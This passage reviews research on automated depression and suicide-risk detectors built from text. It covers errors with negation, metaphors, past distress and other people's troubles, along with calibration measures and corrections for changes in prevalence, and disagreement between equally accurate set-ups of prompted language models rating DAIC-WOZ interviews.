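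The wording of a negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy changed greatly when a statement was negated with a prefix instead of the word "not", even though the meaning was the same. A detector that handles "unhappy" correctly may therefore get "not happy" wrong, so a behavioural test needs several versions of each negation.

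Some of these errors occur even though the model has processed the negation correctly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the internal calculations of open-weight models and found components that handled negation correctly, followed by later ones that promoted a simpler and wrong answer. Switching off the later components greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation.

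A model may also have information about suicidal thoughts without using it. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave suicidal thoughts less weight in depression than experts and patients did. Inside another model, Gemma-3-27B, they could distinguish descriptions of suicidal thoughts from descriptions of low mood and of bodily symptoms. Because the two findings concern different models, they do not show that either model has the information and fails to use it.

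Software can detect negation well when the writing is formulaic. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering on hospital records, includes a classifier that looks for set phrases such as "family history of" and marks each condition in a note as present, absent, past or belonging to a relative. On 189 mentions that physicians had checked, the paper reports an F1 of 0.97 for both negation and past conditions, and 0.90 for family history. Doctors write notes in a fairly standard way, but a detector that reads people's posts about their own lives cannot count on such phrases.

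### Metaphors, jokes and other people's troubles

In *Detecting Mental Disorders in Social Media Using a Transformer-Based Ensemble*, Ovcharuk, Mazurets and colleagues fine-tuned a compact version of BERT for each of five conditions, reaching an average F1 of 0.93, and examined individual errors. In the test run they examined, the depression detector produced no false negatives. Its false alarms were mostly tweets in which "sad" or "depressed" referred to someone or something other than the writer, such as a celebrity or the closure of a phone company. The anger detector flagged someone who wrote that their body felt like a pressure cooker. The anxiety detector missed "I am worried that I cannot cope with my anxiety", which Ovcharuk and colleagues attribute to the word "cannot". This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the word and scoring the sentence again.

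Examples like these do not show how common such errors are. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, give counts for a language model. They had Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, label thousands of posts from the social network Bluesky in two separate tasks. One was to find people disclosing their own mental distress and the other to find people disclosing suicidal thoughts. Two human annotators then labelled a sample from each task and settled their disagreements:

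| | Mental distress | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 250 | 276 |
| Flagged by the model | 152 | 38 |
| Correct flags | 42 | 36 |
| False flags | 110 | 2 |
| Missed | 1 | 29 |

Nearly three quarters of the model's flags for distress were wrong. Many of the wrongly flagged posts were metaphors, campaign messages, general discussion of mental health or remarks about someone else. By contrast, the model made only two false flags for suicidal thoughts but missed 29 of the 65 posts that the annotators had marked.

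The annotators were not clinicians, and their agreement on distress before discussion was only moderate (kappa 0.60), so some of the 110 flags are debatable. Chhetri and colleagues also collected the posts by searching for mental-health terms, which brings in more metaphors and campaign messages than an ordinary feed would. These limitations cast more doubt on the exact rate than on the general finding. A detector trained on the model's labels could still do well in cross-validation, because it would learn to label distress too broadly in the same way.

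Whether flagging a joke is an error depends on what the detector is for. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) uses a language model as a first filter and tells it to accept tweets about the user's own symptoms, even if they are joking or indirect. A later step removes false alarms. This makes sense if some people joke about real symptoms, but anyone who used only the first filter would get many false alarms by design.

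Identifying a figure of speech is also a different skill from judging the severity of the content. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, has labels for the figure of speech (metaphor, pun or irony) and the severity of the suicidal content. Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at identifying the figure of speech and Gemini 3 Pro was best at rating severity. So a detector that passes a test on irony may still misjudge the risk in an ironic post.

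### Distress that is over

A person who writes about getting through a depression two years ago will use many of the same words as someone who is depressed now. Li and colleagues tried to keep the language models from confusing the two by telling them to use only evidence from the past two weeks. On the life-history interviews, precision for single symptoms was still only 0.33 to 0.37, so about two out of three symptoms that the models marked as present did not match the participant's answers in the diagnostic interview. Some of those mismatches were reasonable readings of the transcript. Others came from distress that was over or improving, or from a relative's illness.

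Models also make the opposite error. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compares language models' ratings of posts with those of the communities the posts came from, and examines the models' written reasoning. Models tended to rate distress as "none" if a post ended happily or used the past tense, but they treated worries mentioned as background as ongoing. Dramatic or clinical-sounding labels that people gave themselves also strongly influenced the ratings. One veteran wrote about guilt over a disability rating and mentioned "icky thoughts" about self-harm. The community's consensus was mild distress, but a model confidently answered "none" and treated the post as a routine question about benefits. The paper draws these patterns from selected examples and gives no error rates for them.

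Some developers now put the distinction in the prompt. The prompt for *EDA* (2026), a system that assesses depression from several kinds of data, states that other people's experiences and resolved history do not establish that a participant is depressed now, and that an unmentioned symptom is not evidence against depression. But a model may not follow even a clear instruction, as with the equally explicit two-week rule in Li and colleagues' study.

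Pairs of texts that differ in a single respect can test whether a classifier responds correctly to that difference. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) describes a set of 300 such pairs for health information, including 100 that differ by a negation and 50 that differ in whose condition it is, as in "I have tested positive" and "My mother has tested positive". A depression detector could be tested in the same way with a post about lying awake till four. If "my sister has been lying awake" gets the same score as the original, the detector is reacting to the topic of sleeplessness and not to the writer's own state. Putting the post in the past tense would test whether the detector recognises recovery, although the right answer is less certain because someone who is sleeping again may still have other symptoms.

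## When scores are too sure of "not depressed" and too unsure of "depressed"

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 62% of the posts scoring about 0.62 come from depressed people. Only then can a developer read a score of 0.62 for the post about lying awake till four as a 62% chance that the writer is depressed. A behavioural test cannot confirm calibration, because it only checks how the score changes when someone edits the text. Accuracy, F1 and AUC cannot confirm it either, because all three would stay the same if a developer halved every score and the cut-off.

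### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the test posts into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of depressed cases on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), points above the diagonal mean the model underestimates the true probability, and points below it mean the model overestimates it.

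The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of posts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,o_b - \bar{s}_b\,\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of posts in bin b, N is the total number of posts, o_b is the share of depressed cases in the bin, and s̄_b is the bin's average score. An ECE of 0 is perfect, but even a detector that cannot tell depressed writers from others can reach it. If 30% of writers are depressed, a program that gives everybody a score of 0.30 has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5.

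The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score s and the label y (1 or 0):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the program that gives everybody 0.30 gets 0.21. The Brier score falls when the program's scores match frequencies more closely, and also when they separate depressed from non-depressed people better. A program that separates them poorly is therefore less likely to get a good Brier score than a good ECE, but a poor Brier score does not show whether the problem is the match with frequencies or the separation.

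### A worked example with 1,000 posts

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 posts, 300 of them by depressed writers, and the scores fall into two groups:

| Group | Posts | Average score | Posts by depressed writers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 800 | 0.05 | 120 (15%) | 0.10 |
| High scores | 200 | 0.70 | 180 (90%) | 0.20 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags the 200 high-scoring posts. It classifies 180 of those and 680 of the other 800 correctly, so its accuracy is 86%. Its precision is 90% and its sensitivity is 180 / 300, or 60%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

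The detector's scores are too low. Because its confidence in "depressed" is the score s and its confidence in "not depressed" is 1 − s, low scores make it underconfident in the first answer and overconfident in the second. When it answers "depressed", its confidence is 0.70 but it is right 90% of the time, and when it answers "not depressed", its confidence is 0.95 but it is right only 85% of the time. The average score is 0.18, although 30% of the posts come from depressed writers. That gap of 0.12 equals the ECE, as it always does when the scores in every bin are off in the same direction.

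Correcting the scores to 0.15 and 0.90 would not change any decision at a cut-off of 0.5, so accuracy and sensitivity would stay the same, but it would change how people use the scores. Someone who sees 0.05 will assume a 1 in 20 chance of depression, when the real chance is about 1 in 7. A clinic that used the uncorrected scores to follow up everyone with at least a 10% chance of depression would leave out all 800 low-scoring posts, including 120 by depressed writers.

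If every post has its group's average score, the Brier score is 0.136, and the correction lowers it to 0.120. Poor calibration accounts for the difference of 0.016. The remaining 0.120 is due to the detector's inability to fully separate the two kinds of writer.

Many papers calculate the ECE by comparing the detector's confidence in its chosen answer with its accuracy. This version can miss the fault completely. Suppose 100 posts score 0.30 and 40 of them are by depressed writers, while another 100 score 0.70 and 80 of them are by depressed writers. All 200 scores are 0.10 too low. But the detector answers "no" to the first group and "yes" to the second, so its confidence is 0.70 every time. It is right about 60 + 80 = 140 of the 200 posts, or 70%, so the confidence-based ECE is 0.

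### Where scores that are too low come from

Detectors trained on data with few depressed people give mostly low scores, and those scores are correct for the training data. If a detector cannot tell certain posts apart, and a share q of them come from depressed writers, its average training loss on those posts is lowest when it scores each of them q. For example, if 10% of the training posts are by depressed writers, a post with no informative features should score about 0.10.

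Low scores therefore don't prove that a classifier is underconfident, and neither does low sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5. *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife* tested four models that did not use text. Their sensitivity at that cut-off was only 0.02 to 0.13, yet most of them overestimated the risk of the people they scored at 0.5 or above. *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* tested a model for college students that also did not use text. Its sensitivity was 0.176 at a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.226 raised sensitivity to 0.716 but reduced specificity from 0.963 to 0.710. A badly placed cut-off can cause low sensitivity even if every score is right.

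Scores become too low when the detector is used on a group where depression is more common than it was in training. A post that was correctly scored 0.10 in the old group should score higher in the new one, but the detector still gives it 0.10 because its weights have not changed.

Indirect language, by contrast, makes the detector too sure of "not depressed" without making it too unsure of "depressed". Suppose the training data contains 300 depressed and 700 non-depressed people, and 270 of the depressed and 35 of the others write something the detector recognises as a sign of depression. Among the 695 people who write nothing recognisable, 30 are depressed, so they should score about 0.04. In a new group of the same make-up, half of the depressed people express themselves indirectly, and the detector recognises signs in only 150 of the 300. Now 150 of the 815 people without a recognisable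 sign are depressed, so the true share is 18%, but their score is still 0.04. Among people with a recognisable sign, the true share falls from 89% to 81%, so their score of about 0.89 is now too high rather than too low.

Labelling mistakes can lower scores at both ends. If a share m of depressed people are labelled "not depressed", regardless of how they write, training will multiply every correct score by 1 − m. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues estimate the PHQ-8's sensitivity at 77%, which gives an m of 0.23. A post that deserves 0.90 then scores 0.69, and one that deserves 0.15 scores 0.12. This calculation leaves out people wrongly labelled as depressed, who push scores the other way. The error is hard to detect because the test labels usually have the same fault, so the detector will look perfectly calibrated when measured against them.

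### Correcting for a change in prevalence

The effect of prevalence can be calculated exactly under one assumption, which is that depressed people write the same way in both groups, and so do non-depressed people. Bayes' rule then splits the odds of depression into two factors:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{evidence from the text} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the prevalence in the training data. Moving to a group with prevalence p′ changes only the last factor. Dividing by the old prevalence odds and multiplying by the new ones gives the corrected score s′:

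$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

When a detector trained at a prevalence of 10% is used where prevalence is 30%, the prevalence odds rise from 0.111 to 0.429, so the odds of each score must be multiplied by 3.86 to correct for the change. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.429, which become 1.65, or a probability of 0.62. Without the correction, the detector labels the text "not depressed" with an apparent confidence of 70%, when "depressed" is the better label.

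The same correction turns 0.70 into 0.90 and 0.05 into 0.17, which are close to the observed shares among the 1,000 posts (90% and 15%). A rise in prevalence from 10% to 30% would therefore be enough to explain that detector's behaviour.

This correction requires knowing the new group's prevalence. If it were 20% instead of 30%, the corrected score would be 0.49 instead of 0.62. Developers can estimate this prevalence from a labelled sample of the group, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tries corrections of this kind with as few as 40 labelled people.

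Training on balanced data and then screening the general population reverses the error. The prevalence falls from 50% to 5.7%, which multiplies the odds by 0.060:

| Score from a detector trained on balanced data | Correct score at 5.7% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.94 | 0.49 |

This detector's scores for "depressed" are far too high. A person is more likely than not to be depressed only if the score is above about 0.94.

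Bucur and Dinu (2020), in *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text*, reduced the non-depressed majority in their Reddit training data to twice the size of the depressed class. In the test set, only 79 of 820 users (9.6%) were depressed. For that prevalence, the formula corrects a score of 0.50 to about 0.18. Seven versions of the detector had precision between 0.15 and 0.25. If a flag required a score of at least 0.5, as is usual, the flagged users' scores were on average at least twice as high as they should have been. Another team reached a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.65 on the same test, so besides the mismatch in prevalence, Bucur and Dinu's detector must have separated the two groups less well.

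### Why temperature scaling cannot repair a shift

Developers often correct scores after training with a method called temperature scaling. It divides the number z, from which the detector calculates its score, by a constant T:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature, T, that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A score of exactly 0.5 stays the same, and no score crosses 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore suits a detector that is overconfident in both answers or underconfident in both.

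In the 1,000-post example, both scores need to rise. Moving 0.05 up to 0.15 takes a T of about 1.7, while moving 0.70 up to 0.90 takes a T of about 0.4. No single T can do both. Adding a constant to z, called an intercept, can, because it moves all scores in the same direction. The prevalence correction is itself an added intercept, since multiplying the odds by 3.86 is the same as adding ln 3.86 = 1.35 to z. The best values of each kind give these results:

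| | Low-scoring posts | High-scoring posts | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Best temperature (T = 1.56) | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Best added intercept (1.23) | 0.15 | 0.89 | below 0.01 |
| Observed share of depressed writers | 0.15 | 0.90 | |

Temperature scaling nearly halves the ECE here, but it also lowers the detector's confidence in "depressed", which was already too low. This happens because most posts are in the low-scoring group, so they mainly determine the best T. A paper could still report the lower ECE as a success.

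Platt scaling multiplies z by an adjustable slope and adds an adjustable intercept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it when the reliability diagram shows a shifted or tilted curve. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares Platt scaling with temperature scaling on language models' judgements of how much emotional arousal a text expresses. For two small models and three ways of measuring confidence, temperature scaling left the ECE between 0.17 and 0.40, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.05 or less.

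One result seems to contradict this. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four models to sort posts into "normal", "depression", "anxiety" and "stress". The ECE was 0.056 to 0.060 on test posts from the training dataset, about 0.2 on Reddit comments and about 0.5 on tweets. Depression posts made up 57% of the training dataset but 30% of the tweets. Even so, fitting temperature scaling separately to each platform cut the ECE by 88% on average.

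Pall and Yadav's ECE compares the models' confidence in their chosen answer with their accuracy, pooled across all four classes. BERT was right about only 46% of the tweets, and its ECE of 0.506 suggests an average confidence of around 97%. A high temperature can lower that confidence to about 46%, which removes most of the ECE, but BERT will still choose the same wrong answers. The pooled ECE also does not show whether the scores for depression in particular were too high or too low, before or after the correction.

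Outside text analysis, *Predicting the risk of future depression among school-attending adolescents in Nigeria* shows the limits of adjusting a model's intercept. The model came from Brazil, and its predictions at first agreed poorly with the Nigerian pupils' outcomes. Adjusting the intercept improved the agreement, but predictions between 0.2 and 0.4 were still too high. The calibration slope was 0.7, where 1 is ideal, so the predictions were too spread out, which adjusting the intercept cannot correct.

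### The Brier scores in DECK

Novikova and Shkaruta, who warned that detectors can be too sure of "not depressed" and too unsure of "depressed", also report a Brier score for each of their seven detectors, which might look like a measure of that risk.

Each of those Brier scores equals 1 minus the accuracy. RoBERTa on DAIC-WOZ, for instance, has an accuracy of 68.42% and a Brier score of 31.58%. This is because the published code uses yes-or-no answers instead of scores, which also explains the unusual AUC. The squared error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average is the share of wrong answers. For the 1,000 posts, this code would return 0.14 both before and after the scores were corrected. Novikova and Shkaruta chose their best models by accuracy, AUC and Brier score, so in effect they counted accuracy twice.

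The symptom tests used the detectors' real scores, but the study does not compare those scores with observed frequencies. Its other figures allow a partial check. About 19% of the DAIC-WOZ utterances outside the test set came from depressed people, compared with 30% of those in it. By the formula above, this difference alone would make scores too low, so an utterance that scored 0.36 should have scored about 0.50.

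However, this detector was too sure of "depressed" when it flagged utterances, the opposite of what the warning describes. It had to give an utterance a score of at least 0.5 to flag it, but only 36% of the flagged utterances came from depressed people, so those scores were on average at least 14 percentage points too high. We can't tell whether it was also too sure of "not depressed", because its low scores are unpublished. Depressed people produced 29% of the unflagged utterances, which would be consistent with calibrated scores averaging 0.29.

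### Label smoothing

Ilias, Mouzakitis and Askounis (2023), in *Calibration of Transformer-based Models for Identifying Stress and Depression in Social Media*, describe their study as the first to evaluate calibration for this task. They tried to prevent overconfidence during training with label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With K classes and a smoothing parameter α, the target for each class is

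$$y' = y\,(1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two classes and an α of 0.1, the targets would be 0.95 and 0.05. Ilias and colleagues used an α of 0.001, so their targets were 0.9995 and 0.0005.

They trained eight versions of BERT and MentalBERT, a relative of BERT trained on mental health forums, with extra information about word use. One dataset, Depression_Mixed, has 2,822 forum posts labelled depressive or not. Another, Depression_Severity, sorts Reddit posts into four levels. Averaging the published results over the eight versions gives the following:

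| Dataset | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing | Versions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression_Mixed | 0.061 | 0.048 | 1 of 8 |
| Depression_Severity | 0.106 | 0.105 | 2 of 8 |

Ilias and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves calibration. The results for Depression_Mixed fit that conclusion, but they come from single training runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance. On Depression_Severity, where the researchers used five-fold cross-validation, the average hardly changed. The smoothing is so weak that a detector can give a score of 0.999 and still be below its target, so an effect would be surprising.

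Stronger smoothing would not fix scores that are too low, for the same reason that temperature scaling would not. With an α of 0.1, a detector that would have given 0.05 and 0.70 should give about 0.095 and 0.68, which improves the low score but makes the high one worse. Ilias and colleagues also used the confidence-based ECE, so their figures do not show whether the scores for depression were too high or too low.

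### Detectors with published calibration curves

*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) gives the clearest example of low scores that are too low. Its model combines speech, transcripts and counted features from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Some points at the low end of the model's calibration curve lie above the diagonal, which means depression was more common among low-scoring people than their scores implied. The model was therefore too sure of "not depressed" in places, but it was not too unsure of "depressed", since its high scores matched the outcomes almost perfectly. It flagged 57% of the depressed people and left 91% of the others unflagged.

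Weber and colleagues report an overall calibration error of 0.04 and call the calibration good. Their precision and recall figures are consistent with a test group of just 14 depressed people and 32 others. With so few people, even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show an error well above 0.04 by chance if the calibration curve had five or more bins. The study is therefore weak evidence both for good overall calibration and for the fault at the low end. It also had no external test.

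Other models err differently. *ASYM*, a system that analyses video blogs, reports averages for two datasets:

| Dataset | Range of scores | Average score | Observed share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vlog | above 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| D-Vlog | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LMVD | above 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LMVD | middle range | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The paper finds no systematic bias, but all four averages are three to six points too high.

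In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, the best model's scores were too close to the middle. Its calibration slope was 4.89, so real differences in risk were much larger than the scores suggested. Platt scaling can in principle correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, as well as scores that are too close together, but it did not substantially help here. Such a correction works only if the people in the labelled sample resemble the people the model later scores.

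In *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Mental Health Text Classification*, Kapizov and Kumar report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.183 for a small model that sorts Reddit posts by the forum they came from. In several bins, the model's confidence was higher than its accuracy. Its precision for the depression forum was 0.76 and its recall was 0.57, so it assigned about 2,830 posts to that forum, when 3,774 actually came from it. This is consistent with scores for depression that are too low. However, the model had to choose among five forums, including one about suicide, and a depressed person's post could plausibly appear in either the depression forum or the suicide forum.

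### Language models that state their own confidence

A prompted language model can answer "depressed" and add "90% confident". Most tests of such statements use questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about depression. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them now superseded, on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task of predicting how long people will live, average confidence was 34%, while the true probability of being right was 10%.

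Michael and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model's confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the case. If so, the pattern in this section's title could appear even if prevalence stayed the same. When a depressed person only hints at their symptoms, the case is hard, and the model might answer "not depressed" with too much confidence. A post that names every symptom is an easy case, but the model might still be too unsure when it answers "depressed". Their study did not include depression, so applying their explanation here is a guess.

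Some newer models seem to do better. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares 19 language models on 15 labelling tasks. The stated confidence of three Claude models (Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) had a median ECE of 0.066 to 0.075, while the other 16 models all had a median above 0.157. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration here either. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

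A text may also contain too little evidence for any confident answer, which is common when someone writes about work or football. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) put 500 medical exam questions to five models. GPT-5's confidence was slightly below its accuracy of 82% to 84%. But warnings that clinical details might be missing barely changed the models' confidence. When the researchers replaced the right answer with "insufficient information", some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence.

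Developers with access to a model's internal probabilities can use those instead of the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that, on 2,487 medical questions, the probability of the answer token had a better Brier score than stated confidence for every model tested. The gain was small for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10).

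*DepressLLM* (2025) applies a related method to depression, combining the probabilities that a model assigns to different PHQ-9 scores. Across 740 people, its accuracy was 72.8% overall and 92.9% for the 11.5% of cases with confidence of at least 0.95. The published figures imply an accuracy of about 58% for cases with confidence below 0.5. Answers with higher confidence were therefore more often correct, but these figures combine "depressed" and "not depressed" answers, so the method could still be overconfident in one and underconfident in the other.

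### How general the pattern is

Novikova and Shkaruta warn of a real risk, but scores for depression are not too low in general. Weber and colleagues' model shows one half of the pattern, overconfidence in "not depressed", but the evidence comes from a very small test group. One of the four models in *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife* shows the other half, because it underestimated the risk of the people with the highest scores. The other three tended to overestimate it. *ASYM*'s scores were slightly too high. The precision figures for Bucur and Dinu's detector and for the DAIC-WOZ detector in DECK imply that both were too sure of "depressed". Some prompted language models also overestimate depression.

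How prevalence changes between training and use is a better guide to the direction of the error than the type of model. Scores tend to be too low when a detector trained on a sample with few depressed people is used in a clinic, or when the training labels missed many cases. But most benchmarks contain a much larger share of depressed people than the general population does, so a detector trained on one is more likely to give scores that are too high when used for general screening.

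A detector trained on balanced data may overestimate risk for most people in the general population but still underestimate it in a community where people rarely describe depression openly. The ECE for the whole population would mostly reflect the larger group.

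## Why equally accurate detectors flag different people

Two detectors can each be right about 80 of the same 100 people and still disagree about up to 40 of them, if they make mistakes on different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models fit the data about equally well but make conflicting predictions about individuals. Its simplest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. Each of four models gets a different group wrong and the other three right. All four models are 75% accurate, any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and every case's result depends on which model the developer picks.

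The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. If both are 95% accurate, they can disagree about at most 10% of people. How much they actually disagree has to be measured. In data on criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction. That is a worst case, because they searched for the competing model that disagreed most. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that typical disagreement may be far smaller, since many competing models make largely the same predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the analysis from yes-or-no predictions to risk scores, and shows that competing models can give the same person very different scores.

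D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the more general problem of underspecification, in which training can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found that models trained identically except for the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights, could behave very differently in tests of specific behaviours. A shortcut in the data would not explain this by itself, because it should have given all the models the same fault. A developer whose detector passes a behavioural test therefore cannot assume that it will still pass after retraining.

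In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical image classifiers in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two of 1,000 models differed significantly in accuracy from the best in their batch. Yet the share of images on which the models in a batch did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds.

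### Reading 189 interviews in 880 ways

In October 2026, Baihan Lin measured this kind of disagreement for depression in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. The study used prompted language models, so the set-ups differed in the developer's choices and not in training runs. Lin combined these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 11 open models from six developers, with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters |
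| Wording | fill in the PHQ-8 for the participant; rate as an experienced psychiatrist; count only symptoms the participant reports; answer as the participant; use every cue, including tone |
| Answer format | digits 0 to 3 for each symptom; letters A to D; the same letters in reverse order; or one overall total from 0 to 24 |
| View of the conversation | the participant's words only, or both speakers |
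| Scoring | the most likely answer, or the average of all possible answers weighted by their probabilities |

The overall total was always in digits, which leaves 880 combinations. Each one scored all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews on the PHQ-8's scale and flagged people with 10 points or more. The results were judged against the participants' own PHQ-8 answers. Lin registered the hypotheses and locked the analysis code before comparing any output with those answers, then ran the unchanged procedure once on 86 new interviews from E-DAIC. The new interviews had a fully automatic interviewer and automatic transcripts, and only the 440 combinations that read just the participant's words could be rerun on them.

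No participant got the same answer from all 880 set-ups. One person with a PHQ-8 total of 5 was flagged by exactly half. Many set-ups performed poorly, with AUCs as low as 0.34, so it is more informative to compare the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70. On average, two of these drawn at random disagreed on 40% of participants, and the figure was the same in the new interviews.

An AUC of 0.70 is a low bar, and the AUC ignores the cut-off. Typical set-ups of two models with nearly the same AUC show how much that matters. Per 100 people, 30 of them positive on the PHQ-8, the published figures give these results:

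| Model | AUC | People flagged | Positives missed | Others wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 24 | 14 | 8 | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 80 | 1 | 51 | 48% |

These two are equally good only at ranking people. Lin also looked at the 75 set-ups whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, and found an average disagreement of 12%. This is a fairer estimate of disagreement between detectors that are similar on all three measures, although the 75 were chosen using the same participants' labels. Even so, 53% of participants got a "yes" from at least one of the 75 and a "no" from another.

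### Scores that depend on the model

Lin also estimated how much of the variance in scores came from different sources, using the 330 set-ups that summed probability-weighted symptom ratings. Model choice explained 30.0% of the variance, meaning some models gave higher scores than others across all the interviews. Stable differences between people, which a depression score is supposed to measure, explained 10.5%. In the new interviews, the figures were 26.2% and 13.0%.

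A model that adds five points to everyone's score increases the 30.0% share due to the model without changing the order in which it ranks people. A further 8.1% of the variance came from models differing in how they scored particular participants relative to one another. The shares also depend on which set-ups are compared, and Lin deliberately chose a wide range. With digit answers only, model choice still explained 2.4 times as much variance as stable differences between people.

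The number of people a set-up flagged depended almost entirely on how much it overrated PHQ-8 scores on average. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of over-rating led to about 13 more people being flagged per 100. This relationship is partly automatic, because both quantities come from the same scores. *ADAPTS* (2026), which concerns ratings of clinical interviews, likewise notes that models can reproduce relative severity and still rate consistently too high or too low.

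Some of the choices that shifted scores had nothing to do with depression. Reversing the answer letters, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", moved the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. A developer could avoid this problem by asking for answers as digits, which also gave better rankings (a median AUC of 0.78, against 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters). Other changes are harder to avoid, such as running a model in a compressed form with different software, which changed a median of 21% of Qwen2.5 7B's decisions. Telling models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share flagged by a median of 27 points, but unlike reversing the letters, that instruction changes what counts as evidence.

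### How many people, and which people

Two detectors can disagree because one flags more people than the other, or because they pick different people. If detectors A and B flag shares p_A and p_B, then

$$\text{disagreement} = |p_A - p_B| + 2m$$

where m is the smaller of two shares: people flagged only by A and people flagged only by B. Suppose A flags 24 of 100 people and B flags 80. They must disagree about at least 56. If three of A's 24 are not among B's 80, B alone flags 59 people and A alone flags three, so they disagree about 62, which is 56 + 2 × 3.

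Among the set-ups with an AUC of at least 0.70, Lin found that unequal numbers of flags made about 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement unavoidable. Lenient set-ups flagged nearly everyone whom strict ones flagged, and many more. This overlap does not show that the set-ups ranked people alike, because one that flags 80 people out of 100 will include most of any other set-up's top 24.

To compare the rankings, Lin took the set-ups with probability-weighted scores and an AUC of at least 0.70 and had each select its 57 highest-scoring participants, the number who were positive on the PHQ-8. Pairs of these set-ups now disagreed about 18% of participants (95% interval 15% to 21%). Two random selections of 57 people would disagree about 42%. In a clinic with 30 appointments for 100 people, two such set-ups would fill about nine of the 30 places differently. Disagreement in the new interviews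 was similar, at 20%.

Equal capacity also changed which people the set-ups disagreed about. With the cut-off of 10, participants with few or no symptoms accounted for almost half of the disagreement. With equal capacity, two set-ups disagreed about only 9% of those participants, but about 27% of people with totals from 10 to 14 and 25% of those with higher totals. Many of the people whose place depended most on the choice of set-up therefore had serious symptoms. Reversing the answer letters changed the selection for a median of 21% of participants, so it affected the ranking as well as the number of flags.

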